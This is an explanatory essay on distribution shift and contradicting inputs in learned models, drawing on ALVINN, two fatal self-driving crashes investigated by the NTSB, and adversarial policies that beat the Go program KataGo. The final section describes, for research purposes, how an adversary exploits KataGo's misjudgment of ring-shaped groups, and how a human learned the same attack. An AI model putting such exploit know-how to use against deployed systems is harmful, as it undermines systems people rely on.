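# Why learned models fail on unfamiliar inputs and on familiar-looking inputs that contradict their training

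## What training teaches a model, and two kinds of input on which it fails

Machine learning builds a program from examples. Engineers collect inputs paired with the right answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. The result is a *learned model*, a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs was fitted to examples rather than written by a programmer. A model whose output is an action, such as a steering angle, an arm movement or a move in a game, is usually called a *policy*.

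A learned model can fail on an input unlike any of its training examples. It can also fail on an input that resembles those examples but requires a different response. These failures have different causes and remedies, but people often confuse them, understandably, because a single event on the road can involve both.

### A vehicle that steered by the grass

Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), described ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), an early policy that steered a vehicle from camera images and failed in an instructive way. The network was tiny by later standards. According to Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, it took in an image of 30 rows by 32 columns and had 30 output units covering the steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The highway version had four "hidden" units between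 the input and the output, and each computed its own weighted sum of the pixels. To train the network, a person drove for a few minutes while the computer recorded images and steering. Back-propagation, a standard algorithm, then changed the weights step by step to bring the network's steering closer to the person's.

Pomerleau trained one such network on two miles of a four-lane divided highway. The network drove the vehicle by itself for about four miles, until the vehicle reached a bridge with barriers along the edge instead of grass. It swerved hard, and the safety driver had to step in.

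The cause was visible in the network's weights. The strongest connections came from the upper corners of the image, and the network made little use of the centre and bottom. In the processed image, the grass of the median appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner. The triangle grew as the vehicle drifted left, so the network steered right when the triangle was large. That rule worked along the whole training stretch, but it could not work on a bridge, which has no grass. Guardrails caused the same problem. In a test set of 180 images, the network's steering error more than doubled on the 32 that showed a guardrail, and Pomerleau judged that the network would have left the road there.

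*Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, Scientific American's reprint of Davide Castelvecchi's 2016 Nature article, sets the story in a Humvee on city streets. Both accounts give the same cause. The thesis is more reliable on the setting, because Pomerleau wrote it soon after the drive and Castelvecchi wrote 25 years later.

### Training lowers an average

Write f for the model, x for an input and y for its right answer. A loss function measures how bad the answer f(x) is when the right one is y. For steering, it might be the squared difference between two angles. Training on n examples looks for the f with the lowest average loss:

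average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Statisticians call this quantity the empirical risk. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains why engineers minimise it. They want a low average loss over all the data the model will ever receive, but they cannot collect all of that data, so they minimise the average over a sample instead.

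The sample average is a good stand-in for the true average if new cases come from the *training distribution*, the pattern of how often inputs and right answers occurred together in training. For any given model, the gap between the two averages then typically shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so a hundred times as many examples reduces the gap to a tenth. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) stress in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that this guarantee is narrow, covering only averages and only distributions close to the training one.

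Elsewhere, training does not determine the model's behaviour. Two rules that give the same answers on every training example have the same average training loss, however much they differ on other inputs, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either one. György and colleagues give an example in which the input is two random whole numbers, each with, say, 50 binary digits. One rule answers yes when the first number is at least as large as the second. The other answers yes only when the first is strictly larger. Both rules are simple, both give yes about half the time, and any pair of numbers can turn up in training. But the rules differ only on ties, which turn up about once in 10¹⁵ draws. Their theorem shows that with fewer than about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ examples, every learning procedure will fail to identify at least one of the two rules at least a quarter of the time. A model that learns the wrong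 rule gets every tie wrong, but ties are so rare that its average error is negligible.

So an input can be a problem even if it could have appeared in training. An *out-of-distribution input* is one of a kind that was absent from training or extremely rare in it.

### Two kinds of shift, and the single inputs behind them

Statisticians classify differences between training and use by what changes. In *covariate shift*, the frequency of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. In *concept shift*, the right answer for a given input changes, whether or not the frequency of inputs does. In the notation of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, covariate shift changes Pr(X), the distribution of inputs, but not Pr(Y|X), the distribution of answers given the input. Concept shift, which the notes call concept drift, changes Pr(Y|X).

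If a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons, it faces covariate shift, because the images look different but a cartoon cat is still a cat. The notes' example of the other kind is Google Flu Trends, which used search engine queries to estimate how many people had influenza. It stopped working after a while because the relation between searches and illness had changed.

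Both terms describe whole populations of inputs, whereas a vehicle crashes on one input or a short run of them. Covariate shift can bring out-of-distribution inputs, but it does not always do so. For example, a hospital's patients can grow older on average even though every patient's age appears in the training data. The corresponding term for a single input in the other kind of failure is *contradicting input*, an input that resembles the training data but has a different right answer from the one training taught.

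A contradiction is *visible* if the input contains the evidence that the usual answer is wrong, and *hidden* if it does not. Pomerleau's ALVINN faced a visible contradiction in snow. In its processed images, a road is normally brighter than the ground beside it, but snow reverses this. Networks trained only with snow or only without it could not drive in the other condition. Pomerleau also trained a single network on images from both conditions, and it drove in both, so the pixels must have contained the evidence. More generally, a contradiction is visible if some model with the same inputs can learn to answer both cases correctly.

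Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example of the hidden kind. The pictures stay the same, but all the labels swap overnight, so that what used to be "cat" is now "dog". Nobody can detect the change from the pictures alone.

The definitions overlap, which makes some inputs hard to classify. A photograph of a dog with five legs looks familiar in fur, pose and background. A model that answers "four legs", as image models often do, is relying on its *learned expectation* (called a prior in papers): what a model assumes about a recognised object or scene before using the details of the input. That makes the photograph a contradicting input. But no such image was in the training data, so the photograph as a whole is also out-of-distribution. The same is true of visible contradictions in general, because the evidence that the usual answer is wrong must be somewhere in the input, and that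 part differs from the inputs for which the usual answer was right. Only a hidden contradiction can be entirely in-distribution. Whether a visibly contradicting input counts as familiar depends on whether one compares whole inputs or only the parts that drive the model's answer. ALVINN's bridge fits either category, because the barrier was new, while the lane was unchanged and the network's learned rule about the corner of the image now gave the wrong steering.

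### A line fitted to a curve

The two kinds of input are easier to tell apart in a small calculation than in a road scene. Suppose the true rule is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is a straight line, y = ax + b. The line with the least average squared error is the one whose errors average zero and are uncorrelated with x. The first condition gives a/2 + b = 1/3 and the second gives a/3 + b/2 = 1/4, so a = 1 and b = −1/6.

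The fitted model, y = x − 1/6, is decent. Its typical (root-mean-square) error is about 0.07, and its largest error is 1/6, at the two ends of the range.

At x = 3, the line gives 2.83, but the true value is 9. The line stays close to the curve between 0 and 1 but diverges from it above 1, and no training example showed how the curve behaves there.

The rule can also change while x stays the same. Suppose an unrecorded condition, such as a switch, makes the right answer negative when it is on, and it was off throughout training. With the switch on, the right answer at x = 0.5 is −0.25, but the line still gives 0.33.

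| Input | Line's answer | Right answer | Error | Check that x lies between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5, switch off | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.08 | passes |
| x = 3, switch off | 2.83 | 9 | 6.17 | raises alarm |
| x = 0.5, switch on | 0.33 | −0.25 | 0.58 | passes |

The range check in the last column is about the simplest *out-of-distribution detector*, a monitor that scores how much each input differs from the training data. (Pomerleau built a more sophisticated one for ALVINN.) The range check catches the error at x = 3 but cannot catch the one at x = 0.5, because 0.5 is as typical as any input the model receives.

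If the engineers had recorded the switch as a second input s, 0 for off and 1 for on, the contradiction would be visible, and a range check on s would catch it. But the model still would not learn the switch's effect. If the engineers fit y = ax + b + cs to data in which s is always 0, the term cs is also always 0, so every value of c gives the same training error. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes a number only if the change lowers the loss, so it leaves c at its starting value.

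The two kinds of failure also have different remedies. Wider data helps with x = 3. If the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 3, the best line becomes y = 3x − 1.5, which gives 7.5 at x = 3, much nearer to the true value of 9. But at x = 0.5 the answer moves from 0.33 to 0, further from the true 0.25. The Carnegie Mellon University notes explain that a model too simple to match the truth is a local approximation, and that the best approximation depends on where the inputs lie. Covariate shift can therefore do damage even when every new input falls inside the old range. One standard correction weights each training example by how much more common such inputs are in use than they were in training. Dive into Deep Learning points out that if an input had no chance of occurring in training, its weight would have to be infinite. The correction therefore can't help at x = 3, because the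 original training set has no examples near it to weight.

More data of the same kind helps very little with the hidden switch, so somebody has to measure the switch. If the switch had been on at random in a tenth of the training cases, the best line would be 0.8 times the old one. At x = 0.5 it would give 0.27, where the right answer is either 0.25 or −0.25. If the switch had been on half the time, the best line would be flat at zero, which is wrong for every x except 0.

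### A bound with a term for each failure

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general result that divides in the same place. It concerns models that answer yes-or-no questions. Call the training situation the source and the situation of use the target. Each has its own distribution of inputs and its own labelling rule, which gives the right answer for each input. A model's error is the probability that it disagrees with the rule. Their first theorem holds for any model:

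target error ≤ source error + distance between the input distributions + disagreement between the labelling rules

The distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The disagreement is the average difference between the two rules over source inputs or over target inputs, whichever is smaller.

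Unfamiliar inputs increase the bound's middle term, the distance, while changed answers on unchanged inputs increase its last term, the disagreement. Suppose a model has a source error of 1%. If a tenth of the target inputs are of a kind that never occurred in training, the rest are distributed as in training, and the labelling rule is the same, then the distance is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, the disagreement is zero, and the bound allows a target error of up to 21%. The bound is loose here, because the target error would be 10.9% even if the model got every new input wrong. If instead the inputs are distributed exactly as in training but the right answer has flipped for 5% of them, the distance is zero, the disagreement is 0.05, and the bound is 6%.

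The bound has two limitations that matter for safety. First, it caps only the average error and doesn't show which inputs the model gets wrong, so a model with a target error of 0.1% could still always be wrong in one rare situation. Second, the bound is useless once the distance between the two distributions reaches 1, which happens when some set of inputs is 50 percentage points more likely in one situation than in the other. The ceiling is then at least 100%, which no error rate can exceed anyway. Two distributions with no inputs in common are at distance 2, which puts the ceiling at 200% or more.

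Ben-David and colleagues themselves saw two problems with the middle term. Nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions, and it counts differences that could never cause errors in the kind of model being used. They replaced it with a narrower distance, which engineers can approximate by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the further apart the two situations are. This method requires only inputs from the target, without the right answers, and inputs are usually easy to collect.

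There is no similar way to estimate the labelling term. The paper sets it aside, saying it should be small in practice, which is reasonable for the paper's own examples, such as a spam filter moving from one user to another. For contradicting inputs, this term causes the harm, and target inputs without right answers give no estimate of it, however many there are. The usual test on held-back examples doesn't estimate it either. Those examples come from the same data set as the training examples, so the test measures only the source error. The Carnegie Mellon University notes warn that a check within one data set cannot detect a shift.

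### Shortcuts

ALVINN's patch of grass was a *shortcut*, a cue that predicted the right answer in training but wasn't what made it right. Models can learn shortcuts because training minimizes average error. Suppose a cue gives the right answer in 99.9% of a million training examples. A model that always follows the cue has an average error of only 0.1%, but it gets all 1,000 exceptions wrong.

Pomerleau argued that a longer training drive with some bridges in it would probably not have been enough to fix ALVINN's problem. Grass is a good guide over many miles of highway, so the network could lower its total error by using the grass everywhere, even if this caused large errors on the few images without it. For example, if one image in a thousand shows a bridge, using the grass lowers the total error as long as the extra error on a bridge image is less than 999 times the reduction on an ordinary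 one.

Only a model too small to learn both rules has to make that trade. A larger network could follow the grass where there is grass and the lane markings on bridges, and its loss would be even lower. But bridges make up only a thousandth of the examples, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn the second rule, and none if the training road has no bridges.

Pomerleau's fix was to add structured noise to the training images. On three out of four presentations of an image, the training program recoloured an existing patch or painted in a new one, usually near the upper corners, to look roughly like a passing car or a guardrail. The corners were then no longer a reliable cue, and the network came to rely mainly on the line at the left edge of the lane. Random speckle over the whole image, the common method at the time, had made the network rely even more on the large patch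 of grass, because it obscured the thin lane markings but left the grass intact. With structured noise, the network's steering error on guardrail images fell to about the level of its error on the whole test set. On the highway where the earlier network had failed after 4.0 miles, the new one crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles, a record at the time. The run ended where the width of the road changed, which the painted patches had not trained the network to handle.

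The method required someone to know in advance which part of the image was unreliable. Pomerleau knew that roadsides were unreliable, but when a model has thousands of possible cues, nobody knows all the unreliable ones.

### Many models with the same score

A shortcut like the grass is predictable, because a network trained again on the same road will probably learn to use the grass again. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a different situation, in which the training data favours no particular flaw and the outcome depends on chance. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-back examples from the training distribution. The line example, with its free number c, is a simple case.

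The simplest example in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is an epidemic. In the standard model, each infected person passes the disease on at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 a day, for example, fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and under 5% at the peak of the second. The paper shows two forecasts whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude, and the fitting procedure returned one or the other depending on its starting value of D.

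They then ran the same kind of test on image classifiers that were standard in 2020, training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. On ordinary test images, their mean accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary images did not usefully predict its score on the pixelated ones. On a separate set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, two copies picked at random gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

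The strength of a shortcut can also depend on the seed. In one of their language tests, the researchers checked whether a model that scores sentence similarity rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to a sentence about a man or to one about a woman. Ordinary accuracy barely varied across 100 training runs, but the correlation between the models' gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

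Training the model several times with different seeds gives a rough way to tell the two situations apart. If every copy fails on the same inputs, the data or the design is at fault. If the copies disagree, the data did not determine how the model should handle those inputs. Both causes were present in the pixelation test, but the first mattered more. The copies differed from one another by a few points, whereas they had all lost about 56. Choosing the best of the 50 would have recovered only a small part of that loss, and the engineers would have needed pixelated images to identify it.

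## Two fatal crashes in situations the driving software was not prepared for

When Pomerleau's ALVINN swerved at the bridge, a safety driver stepped in. In two later crashes, the person in the driver's seat did not act in time. In May 2016 a Tesla drove under a lorry trailer near Williston, Florida, and in March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, examined both crashes in detail.

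Both cars combined learned models with rules that engineers wrote by hand. It matters which part went wrong, because better training examples can change only the learned models.

### Williston: a trailer seen from the side

The Tesla, a Model S, was heading east on a divided highway on a clear, dry afternoon. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), it was doing 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, with Autopilot on. Autopilot controlled the car's speed, kept its distance from the vehicle ahead, and steered it within its lane. A lorry coming the other way turned left across the car's path. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which sheared off the roof and killed the car's driver.

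The two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. Neither the Tesla's driver nor the car braked. The car's collision warning and automatic emergency braking were enabled, but neither activated, and its data contain no sign that the software detected the lorry.

The best explanation comes from *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. The car looked for obstacles with a camera and a radar. A chip made by Mobileye classified what the camera saw, using a large data set of images of the *rear* of vehicles. That suited a system meant to prevent cars from running into the back of others, but the side of a trailer would not count as a true target in that data set. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the trailer was moving across the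 road.

Emergency braking also required both sensors to agree. Such a rule makes sense because a car that brakes hard for no reason at 70 mph is itself a hazard. If each sensor independently misses 10% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless scenes, requiring agreement cuts false alarms to 0.01% but raises missed hazards to 19%. The odds were worse at Williston because Tesla had set up both sensors for traffic travelling in the same direction as the car.

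With cruise control on, the car could brake even for something in its path that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, as long as the radar detected it too. The car recorded no such detection. The cruise control had registered no vehicle ahead for the last 95 seconds, so it held the speed the driver had set, as if the lorry were not there.

The camera's classifier was the learned part of this system, and the side of a trailer was an out-of-distribution input for it. The agreement rule and the speed control were hand-written and worked as intended. Adding side views to the training images would not have been enough to make the car brake, because braking also required a response from the radar.

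Investigators recovered no images of the crash, so this account of the camera is based on how Tesla and Mobileye built the system. Track tests support it. When NHTSA drove a Tesla and a Mercedes at realistic dummy vehicles, both cars avoided most of the rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy crossing its path. The limitation was well known. An industry research project had reported the same weakness in 2011, and none of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA surveyed had designed its emergency braking for crossing traffic in models up to 2016. The NTSB concluded that Tesla's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

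### Tempe: five and a half seconds of changing labels

Uber's car was a Volvo fitted with a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. It drove itself on routes that Uber had mapped in advance, while an employee in the driver's seat supervised. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, it was travelling at about 45 mph when a 49-year-old woman began to walk a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.

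According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software first labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of objects with that label and the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed its plan.

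Three rules turned out to matter:

- When an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history.
- An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.
- A pedestrian away from a crossing got no goal either. The software could still predict that such a person would cross, but only from their observed speed and only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

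The car recorded the following sequence.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
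| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but the software did not predict that she would enter the car's lane until the last row. Each time it changed her label, it erased the earlier positions that would have shown her moving sideways. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software combined that short history with the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane.

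The error then affected the steering plan. 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified the woman as an unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane, so it planned to pass her on the right. But she was walking to the right, and within 0.3 seconds she was fully in the car's path and the plan could no longer work.

### How "unknown" came to mean "not moving"

A classifier with a fixed list of labels has to assign one to every object, even if none fits well. A person pushing a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a bicycle. The right label was on Uber's list, but the software never assigned it. The NTSB does not explain why or describe the training images, so its findings don't show whether people pushing bicycles were rare in them.

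The classifier could label an object "other" when it could not identify it. But the next stage assumed that an object with that label was standing still, which turned uncertainty about the object's identity into a definite and, in this case, false claim about its movement. A more cautious rule would have predicted that an unidentified object would keep moving as before. Uber's software could not do this after a label change because it had discarded the object's earlier positions.

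In the terms used for single inputs, this was a visible contradiction. A bicycle in a traffic lane nearly always travels along the lane, and the sensor data showed this one going across it. The rule about tracking history then removed that evidence before the prediction stage could use it. A system can therefore detect a contradiction without passing it to the part that has to act on it.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains that the software used an object's classification to estimate its probable path and intention. Developers usually train classifiers on examples, although the NTSB does not list which of Uber's components were learned. If Uber's classifier was, the learned part failed by repeatedly changing its answer and never reaching the right one. The hand-written rules made that failure much more harmful. The changing labels might not have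 mattered if the software had kept track of where the object had been.

### The second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because the software raised false alarms, and it wanted to allow time for the software to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the pause began.

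If the danger remained after the pause, the car would brake to the limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. But a situation counted as an emergency only if it already needed more braking than the limits allowed, so a second later the collision would usually be unavoidable unless the hazard had moved or had never existed. At Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

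The wrong predictions wasted more time than the braking delay, which news coverage of the crash often focused on. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car had about 48 metres left at 2.5 seconds before impact and needed about 42 to stop within Uber's own limits. A correct prediction at that moment would have left enough room to stop. At 1.2 seconds the car had only about 22 metres left, and under the same limits it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, even without the braking delay.

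Harder braking could have made up for some of the lost time. The Volvo's built-in emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber had it switch off whenever the test software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. In the simulations, the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed the woman in 17 of 20 versions of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

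### Were these failures of supervision?

One could object that we can't learn much about machine learning from either crash, because people were supposed to be watching the road. The NTSB's findings give this objection a lot of support.

The board found that the probable cause of the Williston crash was the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. Tesla's design contributed by allowing the driver to stop paying attention for long periods. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, which have no crossing traffic, but the software let drivers use it elsewhere. Tesla therefore relied on drivers to keep the system within its operating domain, the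 roads and conditions in which it is permitted to run.

The board found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a personal phone, which was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The operator looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

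All of this explains why nobody corrected the software's mistakes, but not why the software made them. Uber put an operator in the car because it expected the software to fail, and driverless taxis have nobody in the driver's seat to step in. NHTSA's finding that the Tesla had no defect meant that the system performed as designed and was in line with the rest of the industry, and such a system can still fail to detect a lorry.

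The objection is stronger when it concerns design. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them to expect it. The situation was therefore common, and more miles of driving would not have changed a hand-written rule that left it out. After the crash, Uber changed the rules so that the software kept an object's history when its label changed, could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road even outside a crosswalk, and no longer paused before emergency braking.

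Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version labelled the woman a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path correctly and braked in time. This suggests that the sensors had supplied enough information to avoid the crash, but the test was Uber's own, and it does not show how much of the improvement came from better labelling and how much from better rules.

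Learned models contributed to both crashes, though less than the headlines implied. In each, the classifying stage failed to identify something an attentive person would have recognised, and the later stages had no safe way to handle that failure.

### Delray Beach and the investigations since

In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla had already tightened its warnings to drivers who took their hands off the wheel, but Autopilot still worked on any road with adequate lane markings.

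On 1 March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 travelling at 69 mph on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) describes a crash very like the one at Williston. The car went under the trailer and lost its roof, and the driver died. The collision warning and emergency braking again failed to activate. The road had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles, so crossing traffic was to be expected.

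This time the car's video survived, and investigators used it to estimate the lorry's speed at about 11 mph. The lorry was therefore visible in the footage, even though it was not yet light. The case also shows how little warnings to hold the wheel can do. The driver had switched on automatic steering only 9.9 seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. Under the settings Tesla introduced in 2016, the first warning at that speed on an open road came after two minutes.

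Since then, US investigators have turned to Tesla's more ambitious driver assistance, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which drivers must still supervise. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla had begun to drop radar in 2021, and FSD relies on cameras alone. The car at Williston was less likely to brake because two sensors had to agree first. A camera-only system removes that requirement, but it has no radar to fall back on when glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view.

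If glare completely hides the car in front, the software cannot detect the contradiction. At best, it can notice that the image is poor and warn the driver. Tesla has a monitor for this purpose, which is similar to an out-of-distribution detector but more specialised. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also found other crashes in similar conditions in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

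By March 2026 the agency had identified nine incidents, including the fatal one. Tesla concluded that an updated monitor might have affected three of them. The true number of crashes may be higher, because gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. On 18 March NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reported that this stage covers about 3.2 million vehicles and is required before the agency can seek a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* counted it as the third concurrent FSD investigation. Another, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road.

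The analysis was still open in July 2026. That month, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item based on Electrek's reporting, described 24 information requests NHTSA had sent Tesla, with answers due by 12 August. In one, NHTSA asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document whose title, in the Chinese version, means "radar saves us".

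## How weak opponents beat a superhuman Go program

Failures are easier to study in the board game Go than in a road crash, which leaves investigators with a single event, incomplete recordings and a driver who should have stepped in. A Go program receives the whole board as its input, and researchers can replay a failure thousands of times. They have done this with KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human but loses to opponents that amateurs can beat. Some of its losses come from positions that its training hardly ever produced. Others come from a common shape that is nearly always harmless but can lose the game under one rule.

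### Capture, liberties and superko

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the group comes off the board. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it and dead if its owner cannot save it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

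Captures can return the game to an earlier position, so most rule sets include a *superko* rule to prevent endless loops. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) distinguish two versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Positional superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones, while situational superko forbids such a move only if the same player would also be next to play.

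### How KataGo learns and chooses moves

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in the board, the recent moves and the rules in force. Its main outputs are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search starts from the current position, follows a promising line of moves to a position it has not yet examined, and uses the network to evaluate that position. It then uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. Each repetition of this process is called a *visit*. The network's move probabilities guide the search, so a move with a very low probability gets few visits.

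The program learns by playing against itself. After each batch of games, training adjusts the move probabilities towards the moves that the search favored, and the winning estimate towards the actual results. The new network then plays the next batch. Volunteers' computers have generated more than 95 million training games since November 2020, according to KataGo's training website. KataGo has therefore trained almost entirely on positions that arise when it plays a copy of itself.

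Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network needs only about 64 visits per move to surpass the best humans.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first posted in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This *adversary* learned much as KataGo had, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. The researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

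A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer play, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that let KataGo pass only when passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Another adversary, trained against the patched program, won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move. Its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

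This adversary lost to amateurs, whom a program stronger than KataGo would have beaten easily. The adversary must therefore have beaten KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

### A ring of stones

The weakness involves stones that form a closed loop, which the researchers call a *cyclic group*. The adversary places a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, and the adversary gradually closes in on it from outside. When the ring loses its last liberty, the adversary captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

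KataGo could defend by capturing the small group inside the ring first, which would give the ring new liberties. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur would get this right virtually every time. KataGo often plays elsewhere instead. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online account of how to play the attack by hand, compares these moves to the slightly slack ones that AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, made when it was far ahead.

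Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate then dropped sharply, often only one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games it fluctuated widely before settling on a loss.

To find where the error arises, the researchers compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one position and left it open in the other. The network's internal activity was similar up to layer 25. At layer 26, a few channels (sets of values that the layer computes across the board) differed sharply. Later training on cyclic positions changed the same channels in a similar way. The network's processing therefore depends on whether the ring is closed, but this doesn't explain why it misjudges closed rings.

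KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned a way of counting liberties that works when a group branches like a tree but fails when the stones loop back on themselves. According to the online account, this is probably not the full explanation, because KataGo does solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group.

Wu also offers an explanation based on the training data. Fights between surrounded groups take an enormous number of forms, and self-play covers the ordinary ones fairly well. But rings are rare in self-play, and too little of what the network learns from other fights carries over to them. Self-play may also keep rings rare, because a network that rates a ring as safe also rates attacking it as pointless, so neither copy of the program is likely to play the moves that would expose the mistake.

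A cyclic position is therefore an out-of-distribution input, but it is hard to notice. Only the complete ring of stones is unusual, because any short stretch of it looks like an ordinary wall.

### A person can do it too

A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. The expert then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. With that head start, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

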